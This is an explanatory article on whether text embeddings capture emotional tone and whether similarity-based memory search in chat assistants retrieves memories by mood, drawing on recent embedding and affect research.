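# Emotional tone in text embeddings and whether memory search matches on it

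## How a chat assistant finds old conversations by similarity

Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude can draw on earlier conversations with the same person. The language model that writes the replies does not keep those conversations, so another part of the system has to choose which old text to put in the prompt with the new message. Many systems choose by comparing embeddings. An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that a model computes from a text. The memory search returns the stored pieces of text whose embeddings are closest to that of the new message.

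Messages have an emotional tone as well as a subject. If embeddings capture that tone, a message written in distress might retrieve earlier distressed messages and miss happier ones on the same subject. For example, a user might write, "I have another interview tomorrow and I feel sick about it." The same user wrote about two earlier job interviews. In April the message was, "The interview went really well, they laughed at my jokes and I walked home grinning." In June it was, "The interview was awful, I froze on the second question and cried on the bus." The user's history also includes chats about recipes, a tax form and a stomach bug. Both earlier interviews are relevant to tomorrow's, and a reply based only on the June message would probably be very different from one based only on the April message.

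### From a text to a list of numbers

*Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (Baidya, 2026) sets out the usual steps, and the small open model from Google described in *EmbeddingGemma* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2025) follows them closely. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its 24 layers then compute 768 numbers for each token. These numbers depend on the neighbouring words as well as the token itself, so "sick" in "feel sick about it" gets different numbers from "sick" in a chat about a stomach bug. The model averages the lists for all the tokens into a single list, expands that to 3,072 numbers and then reduces it to 768. A one-line message and a much longer chat can be compared because both end up as lists of the same length.

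Alibaba's Qwen3 models take the embedding from a single marker at the end of the text rather than from an average, and it has between 1,024 and 4,096 numbers, depending on the size of the model (Zhang, Li and colleagues, *Qwen3 Embedding*, 2025). No single number in either family's embeddings is designed to stand for "jobs" or "sadness".

The usual score for how alike two embeddings are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

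cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions. The bottom is the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For u = (2, 1, 2) and v = (1, 2, 2), the top is 2×1 + 1×2 + 2×2 = 8. Each list has length √9 = 3, so the bottom is 9 and the similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89, which corresponds to an angle of about 27 degrees.

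The score runs from −1, for lists that point in opposite directions, to 1, for lists that point the same way. Doubling v to (2, 4, 4) doesn't change the score, since the top and bottom of the fraction both double. Kisung You (2025), in *Semantics at an Angle*, points out that ignoring length can throw away information, because the length of an embedding sometimes tracks how informative or certain it is. In a memory search, the feeling in a text can therefore affect the ranking only by changing the direction of its embedding, not its length.

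### How training decides what counts as alike

The angles between a model's lists of numbers mean very little before training. They become meaningful through contrastive training, which uses pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer. The training program takes a batch of pairs, embeds all the texts and scores each query against every answer in the batch. It then adjusts the model so that each query scores higher with its own answer and lower with the others. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) explains that this is efficient because a batch of B pairs supplies B − 1 wrong answers for each query, with no extra texts to embed.

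The quantity that training reduces is, in its plainest form,

loss = −log( e^(s₊/τ) / Σ e^(sᵢ/τ) )

where s₊ is the cosine similarity between the query and its partner, the sum runs over all the candidates including the partner, and τ (the "temperature") sets how strongly small differences in score count. Suppose that τ is 0.1, that the partner scores 0.8 and that a single wrong candidate scores 0.6. The fraction is then 0.88 and the loss about 0.13. If training pushes the wrong candidate down to 0.4, the fraction rises to 0.98 and the loss falls to about 0.02. Repeated over millions of pairs, such adjustments arrange the whole space.

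What an embedding model treats as similar therefore depends on the pairs it was trained on. Schechter Vera and colleagues used question answering, sentence similarity, code retrieval and web search for the first stage of training their model, and the material included billions of titles and body texts from websites. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write about 150 million pairs, and later kept about 12 million that scored above 0.7 in cosine similarity. A model trained on paraphrases may not place a question near its answer, and Baidya found that models trained for sentence similarity did substantially worse at retrieval than models trained for retrieval.

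The method also has a known flaw, which is that training pushes apart two texts in a batch that belong together if nobody paired them. This could easily happen to two chats about job interviews. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* warns that such false negatives are likely in large batches and in narrow subject areas. Zhang and colleagues reduce the problem by ignoring any supposed wrong answer that scores more than 0.1 above the right one.

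### One search through a user's history

An assistant could skip the search and put the entire history into the prompt. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 500 questions about past chats, tested this with histories of about 115,000 tokens. GPT-4o answered 87 percent of questions correctly when it received only the relevant sessions and 61 percent when it received the whole history. Newer models may well do better, but a longer prompt still takes more time to process and costs more. Wu and colleagues divide the search approach into indexing, retrieval and reading.

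The system indexes past chats before the user asks anything. It cuts them into pieces, embeds each piece and stores the embedding next to the text. Wu and colleagues got better results from storing single rounds (one user message with the assistant's response) than from storing whole sessions. *On the Structural Memory of LLM Agents* (Zeng, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compares fixed-length chunks with summaries, one-sentence facts and triples that link two things by a relation. The June chat might therefore be stored in the user's own words, or only as "The user had a job interview in June."

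When the new message arrives, "I have another interview tomorrow and I feel sick about it", the system embeds it with the same model, computes the cosine similarity between that embedding and every stored one, and keeps the k memories with the highest scores (the top-k). Baidya estimates that comparing a query with every stored text becomes impractical beyond a few tens of thousands of texts, so very large collections need an index that finds the nearest embeddings approximately. One person's history will usually be smaller than that. Some systems also rewrite the query before searching or give extra credit to recent or important memories.

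In the reading stage, the system places the retrieved texts in the prompt and the language model writes its reply. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) describes a complete cycle of retrieval, reply and storage for an AI companion. The companion retrieves separate sets of long-term and short-term memories by cosine similarity, discards any below a fixed minimum score, and adds the exchanges just before and after each relevant short-term memory. These go into the prompt with the recent messages and a user profile. After replying, the companion stores the new exchange, so later searches can return tonight's worried message.

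How much a small difference in score matters depends on k. Suppose, with invented figures, that the two interviews score 0.62 and 0.60 against the new message, the stomach bug 0.41 and the tax form 0.15. With k = 1, the gap of 0.02 keeps one interview out of the prompt. With k = 2, both get in and the gap affects only their order. In real settings k can be much larger. *Memory Makes the Difference* (2026) stores each turn of a chat as one memory and retrieves 100 of them, which at its average lengths comes to between 22,000 and 32,000 tokens. A user with two interviews in the history would then almost certainly get both back, but might not if the history also held several hundred messages about a long and mostly miserable job hunt.

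### Searching by words instead

A dense retriever ranks texts by their embeddings. Lexical search, the older approach, ranks texts by the words they share with the query. Its standard formula, BM25, adds up points for each shared word, with more points for words that recur in the memory and for words that few other memories contain. *EvoMemBench* (2026), a benchmark of memory for AI agents, still treats BM25 as a strong baseline, particularly for isolated facts and keywords.

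BM25 and a dense retriever treat the interview example differently. The April and June messages each share exactly three words with the new one ("interview", "and" and "I"), each word occurs once per message, and both messages are fifteen words long, so BM25 gives them identical scores. It may well rank the chat about the stomach bug above both, because that is the only memory containing "sick". A dense retriever can separate the two interviews, since "awful", "froze" and "cried" affect an embedding even though none of them appears in the query. We would have to measure whether those words bring June closer to "I feel sick about it" than April, but with a dense retriever, feeling can affect the ranking without a shared word.

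Each approach also misses things that the other finds. *Knowledge Access Beats Model Size* (2026) gives the example of "Are you seeing anyone?", which dense search can match with a question about marital status even though they have no wording in common. For a question about a trip to the Amalfi Coast, dense search might return any memory about travel, while BM25 matches the name. Hybrid systems run both searches and merge the two rankings.

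*T-Mem* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that both kinds of search find only memories that resemble the query on the surface, and miss those with a less obvious connection. *KITE* (2026), a preprint led by a company that works on AI memory, replaces embeddings entirely with an index of topics, arguing that a high similarity score does not establish that a memory answers the question. Both papers argue for their own replacements, but both also treat similarity search as the prevailing method.

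It is harder to establish how the best-known products search. Anthropic's help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* states that Claude searches past chats with retrieval-augmented generation, a general term for fetching text and adding it to a prompt. The term covers both lexical and dense search, and the page does not specify the ranking method. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* does not specify one either, though it explains that ChatGPT looks through a user's history only when doing so is likely to improve a response. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a second route, a background process that builds up a picture of the user from many chats, outside any single search. Findings about cosine similarity therefore apply directly to the systems that publish their design, but apply to Claude and ChatGPT only if they rank chats that way.

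### Describing the feeling in a text

Testing whether a search responds to feeling requires a way to record the feeling a text expresses. Psychologists commonly use two scales, valence and arousal. Valence runs from negative (unpleasant) to positive (pleasant), and arousal runs from calm to stirred up. Panic and gloom both have negative valence, but panic has much higher arousal. Another approach is to sort feelings into named categories such as fear, sadness, anger and joy.

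The choice affects which messages would count as a match. The new message and the June message are both negative and agitated, but the new one is fearful, while sadness or shame describes the June one better. The April message is joyful, with about the same level of arousal as the other two. The new message therefore matches the June message on valence but arguably matches neither on category, and arousal hardly distinguishes the three.

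Researchers label texts for these properties in two main ways. The first is to ask many people to rate single words, often on a scale from 1 to 9, and then average the ratings of the words in a text. This takes little work and can be done for any amount of text, but it ignores context. If "interview" had a rating of 5, "tomorrow" 6 and "sick" 2 (again invented figures), the new message would average 4.3, only a little below neutral, but most readers would not take it that way. Word ratings also miss negation, since "not happy" still contains "happy". The second way is to have annotators read whole sentences and score them or pick a category. This captures context but takes more work, and annotators often disagree, particularly over similar categories. Researchers then average the scores or keep the majority label, which can make a mixed feeling look simpler than it was.

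If two memories are both about interviews and clearly differ only in feeling, which one does the search return, and does the user's mood determine the result?

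## What it would mean for the search to match on feeling

A tester can't answer that question with the April and June messages, because they differ in more than feeling. In April the interviewers laughed at the user's jokes, and in June the user froze on the second question. If "I have another interview tomorrow and I feel sick about it" brings back the June message rather than the April one, the cause might be the misery in the June message, or it might be that people who feel sick before interviews often write about freezing in them. To separate these two causes, a tester needs tone pairs, which are pairs of texts with the same topic, facts and length that differ only in tone. Tone means the feeling a text expresses, not the events and subjects it is about.

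### A definition with four scores

The tester writes the query in two versions. The negative version, q−, is the message about feeling sick. The positive version, q+, is "I have another interview tomorrow and I feel great about it." A stored memory also gets two versions. In m− the user wrote, "The interview lasted an hour, there were three people on the panel, and I walked home miserable." In m+ the last word is "delighted". With s for cosine similarity, the tone match is

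tone match = [s(q−, m−) − s(q−, m+)] − [s(q+, m−) − s(q+, m+)]

The left bracket is the lead of the miserable memory over the delighted one when the query is worried. The right bracket is the same lead when the query is cheerful. Subtracting one from the other leaves only the part of the lead that depends on the query's tone. With invented scores:

| | Miserable memory (m−) | Delighted memory (m+) | Lead of the miserable memory |
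|---|---|---|---|
| Worried query (q−) | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Cheerful query (q+) | 0.70 | 0.72 | −0.02 |

The tone match is 0.03 − (−0.02) = 0.05. A value of zero would mean the query's tone makes no difference to the lead, and a negative value would mean distress favours happier memories. One set of four texts proves little, since "great" and "delighted" may simply occur together often in the training data. A real test would average the tone match over many sets with different topics and wording.

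The formula has a simpler form that shows when a tone match can exist. If we scale every embedding to length 1, which doesn't affect the cosine, the similarity of two texts is just their dot product. Multiplying out then gives

q−·m− − q−·m+ − q+·m− + q+·m+ = (q− − q+)·(m− − m+)

Each bracket on the right is a tone shift, the change in a text's embedding when its tone goes from positive to negative. Their dot product is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. The tone match is therefore positive when the angle between the query's shift and the memory's shift is less than 90 degrees, and zero when the shifts are at right angles, however large they are.

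This also limits how large a tone match can be. The distance between two unit-length embeddings with cosine similarity c is √(2 − 2c). If the two queries have a similarity of 0.95 to each other, and so do the two memories, each shift is about 0.32 long and the tone match can be at most 0.1. The angle between the shifts would then have to be 60 degrees to give the 0.05 in the example. The limit is probably lower for long texts that differ in only a few words. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives two long sentences about research grants that differ by two words and have a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raises the similarity to 0.98. If a change of tone left the two queries at least that similar to each other, and the two memories too, the tone match could be at most 0.04.

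Work on chat models makes it plausible that tone shifts different texts in a common direction, though this still needs to be measured. Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, computed the average difference between a model's internal numbers for texts with and without a given emotion, then added that difference to the internal numbers as the model wrote. In one of the better settings, GPT-4o rated about 75 percent of the open-ended answers as expressing the intended emotion. That would be hard to achieve if sadness about jobs and sadness about illness had nothing in common inside the model. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports a consistent arrangement of emotions, which holds up when distances are measured by cosine. Both studies concern the internal states of language models, though, and a retrieval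 model's training may preserve less of this structure.

A published measure, the Attribute Alignment Gap, closely resembles the tone match. *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind* (Naser Moghadasi, 2026) defines it as the average similarity of texts with the same label minus the average similarity of texts with different labels. For the four scores above, the gap would be 0.73 − 0.705 = 0.025, exactly half the tone match. The paper uses a different kind of text, film-review sentences that people had labelled positive or negative. A good review and a bad one usually describe different things about different films, so a gap between them may partly reflect those differences in content.

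### Other reasons for getting unhappy memories back

A search with no tone match could still return mostly distressed memories to a distressed user. One possible cause is an overall valence skew, a tendency to score negative (or positive) memories higher whatever the tone of the query. Suppose the worried query scores 0.76 with the miserable memory and 0.71 with the delighted one, and the cheerful query scores 0.74 and 0.69. The miserable memory leads by 0.05 both times, so the tone match is zero. A tester who tried only the worried query could easily mistake that lead for a tone match.

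The average of the two leads measures the skew, which is 0.05 here and 0.005 in the table above. Skew and tone match can also occur together. With leads of 0.06 and 0.01, the tone match is again 0.05, but the miserable memory ranks higher for both queries, including the cheerful user's. Trying to fix the problem by removing the tone match would still leave the miserable memory ahead.

A user's history may be mostly negative, especially if they turn to an assistant mainly when things go wrong. If they have written 100 messages about a job hunt and 80 are unhappy, even five picked at random will include four unhappy ones on average. The right baseline for the search results is therefore the proportion of unhappy messages among all the user's messages on the same subject, rather than 50% or the proportion in the whole history, which also includes messages about things like recipes and tax forms.

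Matching on feeling is harder to detect when a topic usually comes with a particular mood. "Dad's scan is tomorrow and I'm scared" will bring back earlier chats about hospitals, and the user will have been frightened in most of them. A search that ignored feeling would return the same chats. In a real history we can't remove the topic and see what remains, because bad feelings and bad events tend to occur together.

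People who feel differently about the same event may, however, also report different facts about it. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* (West, Mulligan and Lindquist, 2026) describes two people who have stitches for similar injuries, one of whom feels fear and the other disgust. The paper's theory predicts that the frightened person may remember a larger needle and the disgusted person a dirtier room. This is still a prediction, but if it is right, real chats would contain very few natural tone pairs, in which the facts match and the feeling differs, and testers would have to write their own.

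### Hard cases for the definition

A user might write, "We buried my grandfather on Friday after two years of pain, and I feel lighter than I have in months." The event is sad, but the tone is mainly relief, so the message belongs with the positive memories. An average of word ratings could well class it as negative because of "buried" and "pain". If a despairing message about another death retrieves this one, the shared topic is enough to explain the match. The other message in the tone pair would keep the burial and the two years of pain and change only the ending, perhaps to "and I feel worse than I have in months."

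An unemotional account of a disaster also separates event from tone. "The flat flooded on Tuesday. The water reached the sockets and the electrician is coming on Monday" describes something bad but expresses almost no feeling, so it counts as neutral. The formula works equally well with a neutral version in place of the positive one. Annotators asked whether the text is negative will probably say yes because of the flood, so the instructions should ask what feeling the writer expresses.

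Sarcasm often uses positive words to express a negative feeling. "Oh brilliant, another interview, just what I needed" has a negative tone because most readers would take it that way. If its embedding mainly reflects the words "brilliant" and "just what I needed", the query may score higher with cheerful memories, and the tone match for that set of texts will be negative. There is little reason to expect embeddings to correct for this. When Naser Moghadasi tested whether a simple predictor could detect irony from one recent model's embeddings, it did only 4.6 percentage points better than always guessing the more common label. Detecting irony isn't quite the same as detecting which feeling a text expresses, so a test needs to report results for sarcastic queries separately.

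"I'm fine" expresses very little on its own, but after "He moved out this morning", most readers would take it as a sign of distress. An embedding of the whole exchange can reflect that context, but an embedding of the message alone can't. The workable rule is to judge tone from exactly the text that the system embeds. By that rule, "I'm fine" embedded alone is neutral or mildly positive, even if the user is in tears, so a search that doesn't connect it with earlier distress hasn't failed to match on tone.

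An emoticon can produce a tone match just because it appears in both texts. Suppose the query and a memory both end in ":(". Changing the query's emoticon to ":)" changes only its tone, and may well reduce the unhappy memory's lead. This is a tone match by the formula. But BM25, the word-based formula, would show the same effect if it treated the emoticon as a word, so the cause may be the shared characters rather than the shared feeling. A tester can check by expressing the feeling differently in each text, with ":(" in the query and "gutted" in the memory. If the tone match disappears, it came from shared wording. Real users do repeat their emoticons and favourite complaints, so the effect would still matter to them, and it seems better to report both results than to discard the first.

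### Mood and memory in people

Human memory has a similar effect, which psychologists call mood-congruent memory. Faul and LaBar (2023), in *Mood-congruent memory revisited*, describe it as a bias in emotional memory towards content that fits a past or current mood. Latgé-Tovar, Bertrand and colleagues (2022), in *Mood-congruent memory in healthy adults*, distinguish it from mood-dependent memory, in which people recall any kind of material better when their mood is the same as when they learned it. For example, someone who learned a recipe while sad might recall it more easily when sad again. A memory search can't reproduce that, because the text of the recipe contains no trace of the user's mood. Matching on tone is closer to mood-congruent memory, but the search uses only the words, so a distressed user and one pretending to be distressed will get the same results from the same message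 and history. Faul and LaBar also discuss how recalling content that doesn't fit a person's mood can help to repair it, but similarity search has no step designed to retrieve content for that purpose.

### The argument in four premises

The claim that a message written in distress brings back earlier distress, and that this reaches the assistant's reply, depends on four premises:

1. The embedding of a text contains its tone.
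2. Cosine similarity responds to that tone.
3. The response is large enough to change the top-k.
4. The later steps of the memory system preserve the change.

If any one of them is false, the claim fails for that system, though some other kind of valence bias may remain.

Researchers usually use a probe, a simple predictor trained on frozen embeddings, to test whether an embedding contains tone. If a probe trained on tone pairs about some topics did no better than chance on tone pairs about others, that would be strong evidence against the premise. The test topics have to be new because otherwise the probe may just learn to associate topics with tones, such as funerals with sadness. Naser Moghadasi's probes correctly classified up to 91.3 percent of review sentences as positive or negative, which gives the premise some support, although those sentences weren't tone pairs.

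A probe can succeed even when tone hardly affects the cosine. If one of an embedding's 768 numbers is always 0.1 in negative texts and −0.1 in positive ones, and none of the others depends on tone, a probe that uses only that number will be right every time. But in the cosine of two unit-length embeddings, that number adds only 0.01 if the tones agree and subtracts 0.01 if they differ, and the other 767 numbers determine the rest of the score. The tone match is 0.04. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, found something similar for linguistic information. It lay in weighted combinations of the numbers, and cosine similarity, which weights them all equally, did not reflect it.

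The premise about cosine similarity would fail if the average tone match over many sets of texts were indistinguishable from zero in a test sensitive enough to detect a small one. Naser Moghadasi found gaps of 0.003 to 0.064 between same-label and different-label sentences, so the test would need to be quite sensitive. Good evidence of a tone match would also show that the embedding contains tone, since the score can't respond to tone that isn't there. But an embedding can contain tone without the score responding to it, so high probe accuracy alone is little help in predicting what a search will return.

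Whether a tone match changes the top-k depends on how close the memories' scores are. In the worked example, the gap between the two memories changed by 0.05 when the query went from worried to cheerful. A change of that size can reverse the order of an unhappy memory and a happy one only if their scores would otherwise be within 0.05 of each other. It would normally be far too small to lift a chat about a tax form above one about an interview. But among several hundred messages about the same job hunt, many scores may be so close that 0.05 moves a memory dozens of places.

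To refute this premise, a tester would have to show that changing the query's tone alters the top-k no more than an ordinary rewording does. The comparison is essential because replacing "I have another interview tomorrow" with "Tomorrow I've got another interview" also moves the embedding slightly, and may swap a few memories near the cut-off, without any change of feeling.

The last premise concerns the parts of the system other than the similarity score. If the system stored the June message as "The user had a job interview in June", the misery was lost before the search began. If it rewrites the new message as "past job interviews" before searching, the worried and cheerful versions become the same query. Testing the premise means running the complete system with both versions and comparing the memories that reach the language model, then the replies. The premise fails if the raw search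 returns different memories for the two versions but that difference is gone by the time the model receives its prompt.

These other parts can also introduce a bias. A summariser that records setbacks and leaves out successes would fill the prompt with unhappy memories even if cosine similarity ignored tone completely. The worried and the cheerful user would both get these memories, so this would be an overall valence skew rather than a tone match.

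## How much emotional tone an embedding contains

Ciani, Schweiger and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of whether embeddings contain emotional tone. In *A Comparative Study on Affective Cues in Text Embeddings*, they trained probes on embeddings from twelve models to predict how people had rated or labelled texts for emotion.

The models range from EmbeddingGemma, with 300 million parameters, to KaLM Embedding v2, with 12 billion, and include commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Voyage. The human judgements came from three collections, each linked to a different psychological theory. The first contains ratings from −1 to 1 of about 55,000 English words and short phrases for valence, arousal and dominance (how much control a word suggests, which is higher for "furious" than for "trapped"). The second has intensity scores from 0 to 1 for almost 6,000 words on each of eight emotions,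 such as joy, trust and fear. The third, GoEmotions, contains more than 54,000 Reddit comments with 27 emotion labels, which Ciani and colleagues merged into six basic emotions and a neutral category. Only the comments are whole sentences, so they are the closest of the three to chat messages.

For each model and collection, they trained four kinds of predictor. The linear one multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds the results. The nearest-neighbour one finds the training texts with the closest embeddings and combines their labels. The other two, boosted decision trees and a small neural network, can also use combinations of numbers that a weighted sum would miss.

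### Keeping related words apart

High scores for predicting word ratings can be misleading. If "pleasure" is in the training data and "pleasurable" is in the test data, their embeddings will be close together, and a predictor can reuse the rating. The same can happen with synonyms such as "calm" and "peaceful". This is called leakage, and a random split of the word list would produce a lot of it.

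To limit how often closely related words appear in both the training and test data, Ciani and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy from general to specific. They scored pairs of words by how closely related they are in the hierarchy, linked the pairs that scored above a threshold, and ran a clustering algorithm to find groups of closely linked words. They put each group entirely in either the training data or the test data. A predictor trained on "calm" should therefore not be tested on "peaceful".

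They also tried a simpler split, which keeps words together only if they share a stem. They measured success with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average rating. For one model, Linq Embed Mistral, the neural network's R² was 0.703 with the simpler split and 0.667 with the stricter one. Leakage probably explains some of the difference, but the mean squared error was also slightly higher with the simpler split (0.065 against 0.061), so its test words must have had more varied ratings, which raises R² for the same error.

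Ciani and colleagues took this precaution only for the two word lists. For the Reddit comments, they kept the standard test set, so comments on the same subject or with nearly the same wording can appear in both the training and test data.

### What the predictors found

KaLM Embedding v2 with the neural network predicted valence, arousal and dominance best, with an R² of 0.677. Its mean squared error was 0.059, so a typical prediction missed by about 0.24 on the scale from −1 to 1. The weakest model, Nomic Embed v2, reached an R² of 0.476. KaLM also had the best R² for the intensities of the eight emotions, at 0.540. Ciani and colleagues suggest this score is lower because there are eight values to predict instead of three, and fewer words to learn from.

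A complicated predictor can sometimes learn a task from the training examples even when the embedding doesn't make the answer easy to find. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that used control tasks to separate what a representation contains from what the predictor can learn by itself. Ciani and colleagues report no such control, but their linear predictor, which has much less room to learn the task by itself, still reached 0.637 with KaLM. A weighted sum of the values in these word embeddings can therefore recover most of their emotional information.

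Macro F1 measured performance on the Reddit comments. F1 combines precision (the proportion of assigned labels that are correct) and recall (the proportion of correct labels that the predictor finds), and the macro score averages F1 across categories, giving rare and common ones equal weight. Google's Gemini Embedding 001 with the neural network scored highest, at 0.600. Its average precision was 0.71 and its average recall 0.53, so it missed nearly half of the labels that people had assigned. The GoEmotions paper reports 0.64 for BERT, an older language model, after fine-tuning, which adjusts the model itself to the task. The paper doesn't give the confidence threshold for assigning a label, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, general-purpose embeddings seem to preserve much of what a specially trained model of that generation could extract. The smaller EmbeddingGemma scored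 0.590, which was not statistically significantly different from Gemini's score, so size mattered little here.

A probe's accuracy also depends heavily on the kind of text. The 91.3 percent accuracy Naser Moghadasi reported was for film reviews. With Microsoft's Harrier-0.6B, a probe for six emotions beat always guessing the most common label by 35.6 percentage points, but a probe for positive, negative and neutral tweets beat it by only 9.7. Messages to a chat assistant are probably more like tweets than film reviews, so the accuracy for reviews may be a poor guide for them.

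Another reason for caution about the highest scores is that some of the twelve models accept an instruction along with the text, which Ciani and colleagues used to ask for emotion. For the Reddit comments, KaLM's instruction was "Classifying emotion". A memory search would normally use a general retrieval instruction or none, and the resulting embeddings might contain less tone. But the effect of such settings is hard to predict. When Naser Moghadasi switched one of Jina's models from its retrieval setting to its classification setting, a linear probe's accuracy on film reviews fell slightly, from 86.2 to 83.9 percent.

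### Valence by itself

Ciani and colleagues combine valence, arousal and dominance in a single score and report no separate result for valence, even in their appendix. Weak results for arousal could therefore hide strong results for valence, which matters most in a tone match between distressed messages.

Other studies suggest that valence is the easiest of the three to predict. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) used GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, with ratings for up to 13,915 words. Predictions correlated with human ratings at 0.73 for valence, 0.67 for dominance and 0.58 for arousal. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) found a correlation of 0.71 for valence in the internal states of a language model. It plausibly suggests that results for arousal are weaker because arousal depends more on the situation, which a word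 by itself doesn't supply.

In *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026) tested embeddings of whole sentences from a multilingual model trained for sentence similarity. They separately averaged the embeddings of clearly positive and clearly negative sentences, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction of valence. They then scored new sentences by how far their embeddings extend in that direction. These scores had rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 with human valence ratings in three collections of text.

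The correlation for arousal was only 0.36 in EmoBank, a collection of letters, blogs, news and other prose, but 0.65 in Facebook posts. Human raters also agreed much less about arousal in EmoBank, so the low correlation may partly reflect unreliable ratings. If so, a search might separate panic from gloom better than the EmoBank result suggests. The study used one older model with 278 million parameters, and newer models may do better.

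The embeddings of neutral sentences lay off the straight line between the positive and negative ones, which gave the cloud of embeddings the curved shape in the paper's title. A flat report that water has reached the sockets might therefore differ from an upset version in more than valence, which complicates tone pairs that use a neutral text in place of a positive one.

### Why nearest neighbours are a better guide to search

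Like a memory search, the nearest-neighbour predictor starts by finding the closest embeddings. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the best setting on the Reddit comments used four neighbours. If the four comments closest to a fearful comment are mostly fearful, the predictor labels it correctly, and a search for similar comments would also return mostly fearful ones. A linear predictor, however, can succeed even when the closest comments express many different feelings.

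The table gives the macro F1 of both predictors on the Reddit comments. The second column shows whether each model accepts free-form instructions, offers a few fixed task settings, or does neither.

| Model | Prompt support | Linear | Nearest neighbours | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Embedding 001 | Task settings | 0.594 | 0.575 | 0.019 |
| EmbeddingGemma | Task settings | 0.568 | 0.546 | 0.022 |
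| KaLM Embedding v2 | Instructions | 0.588 | 0.544 | 0.044 |
| Qwen3 Embedding 8B | Instructions | 0.573 | 0.525 | 0.048 |
| Multilingual E5 Large Instruct | Instructions | 0.549 | 0.499 | 0.050 |
| Linq Embed Mistral | Instructions | 0.568 | 0.500 | 0.068 |
| Nomic Embed v2 | Task settings | 0.514 | 0.429 | 0.085 |
| Sentence T5 XXL | None | 0.506 | 0.420 | 0.086 |
| Jina Embeddings v4 | Task settings | 0.508 | 0.412 | 0.096 |
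| LLaMA Embed Nemotron 8B | Instructions | 0.521 | 0.425 | 0.096 |
| Voyage v3 Large | None | 0.498 | 0.399 | 0.099 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | None | 0.564 | 0.437 | 0.127 |

Every model did worse with nearest neighbours than with a linear predictor, but the size of the drop varied widely. The linear predictor finds nearly as much emotion in OpenAI's embeddings as in Gemini's, but nearest neighbours in OpenAI's share an emotion far less reliably. Rare emotions don't fully explain OpenAI's drop, because its F1 still falls from 0.646 to 0.542 when every label counts equally, rather than every category.

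The three models without prompt support lost about 0.10 on average, and the other nine about 0.06. Prompting a model for emotion may bring texts with the same emotion closer together. If so, the prompted models' nearest-neighbour scores overstate how well an ordinary memory search would match on emotion. This is only a possibility, because there are so few models and Nomic and Jina lost nearly as much as the unprompted ones. But it makes the results for OpenAI, Voyage and Sentence T5 more relevant to a system that embeds messages without any instruction.

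It also matters how the predictor measured closeness. Ciani and colleagues report tuning the number of neighbours and how much each one counts, but don't state which distance they used. If they used straight-line distance, it might have chosen different neighbours than cosine similarity would. But for embeddings of length 1, straight-line distance depends only on the cosine, so both measures rank neighbours in the same order. Kellogg notes in *Emopoint*, a blog post about extracting emotion from embeddings, that OpenAI's embeddings have length 1. OpenAI's score of 0.437 should therefore hold for cosine similarity too, unless Ciani and colleagues first rescaled the individual numbers in the embeddings.

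The difference between the predictors was usually smaller on the word ratings. With KaLM, R² was 0.637 for the linear predictor and 0.591 for nearest neighbours, and with Sentence T5 nearest neighbours did slightly better (0.581 against 0.564). Nearest neighbours did fairly well even though the split had removed many of each test word's closest relatives from the training data, while a real search could return them. A sentence contains much more besides its emotion than a single word does, which may be why neighbours are less reliable for sentences.

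These results don't measure how often a user's own memories would match on feeling. The predictor searched tens of thousands of comments, so it could often find one that resembled the test comment in both subject and emotion. A user with 300 stored messages may have only two about job interviews, and the closest one might match in subject but not in mood.

Plots of the embeddings show similarly mixed results. Ciani and colleagues reduced the embeddings to two dimensions and found that comments expressing disgust, fear or sadness tended to cluster, while those expressing anger, joy or surprise were scattered. The words from the second list separated sharply into two groups, but these don't correspond to pleasant and unpleasant feelings because the study, following one theory of emotion, counted anger as positive, along with joy, trust and anticipation.

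Naser Moghadasi measured how much of the variation among film review embeddings lay along the direction from the average negative review to the average positive one. The share was 2.4 percent for a small model from 2021, 4.3 percent for Qwen3-Embedding-4B and 6.7 percent for E5-large. That is a lot for one direction, since an average direction among Qwen's 2,560 would hold only 0.04 percent. But over 90 percent of the variation in each model lay outside this direction. The share for feeling would probably be lower still in a chat history, which also varies between topics such as recipes, tax forms and interviews.

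### How tone gets into the numbers

Models learn much of what they represent about a word from the words around it. "Miserable" and "gutted" occur in similar contexts, so a model trained on enough text will give them similar numbers even if nobody labels either word as unhappy. GloVe learns only from how often words occur near each other, and *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* could still predict valence from its embeddings. Words such as "stunning" and "celebrate" were at the positive end, and words about crime and moral condemnation, such as "violent" and "heinous", were at the negative end.

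Context is an imperfect source of emotional tone, though, because words with opposite meanings often appear in the same contexts, as when an interview goes "brilliantly" or "terribly". *Representing affect information in word embeddings* (2022) found that word embeddings from the standard version of BERT contained little information about valence, arousal or dominance. They contained more after fine-tuning on emotion tasks, or when emotional text surrounded the word.

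Training for retrieval might even reduce the difference between the embeddings of opposite sentiments. Naser Moghadasi argues that training that rewards shared topics should move "this film is superb" and "this film is dreadful" closer together, because they match almost perfectly in topic. This is plausible, but the paper does not compare the same model trained with and without such pairs. In its tests, probe accuracy rose from 77.4 percent for the 2021 model to about 91 percent for the best recent ones, so retrieval training doesn't remove sentiment from the embeddings altogether.

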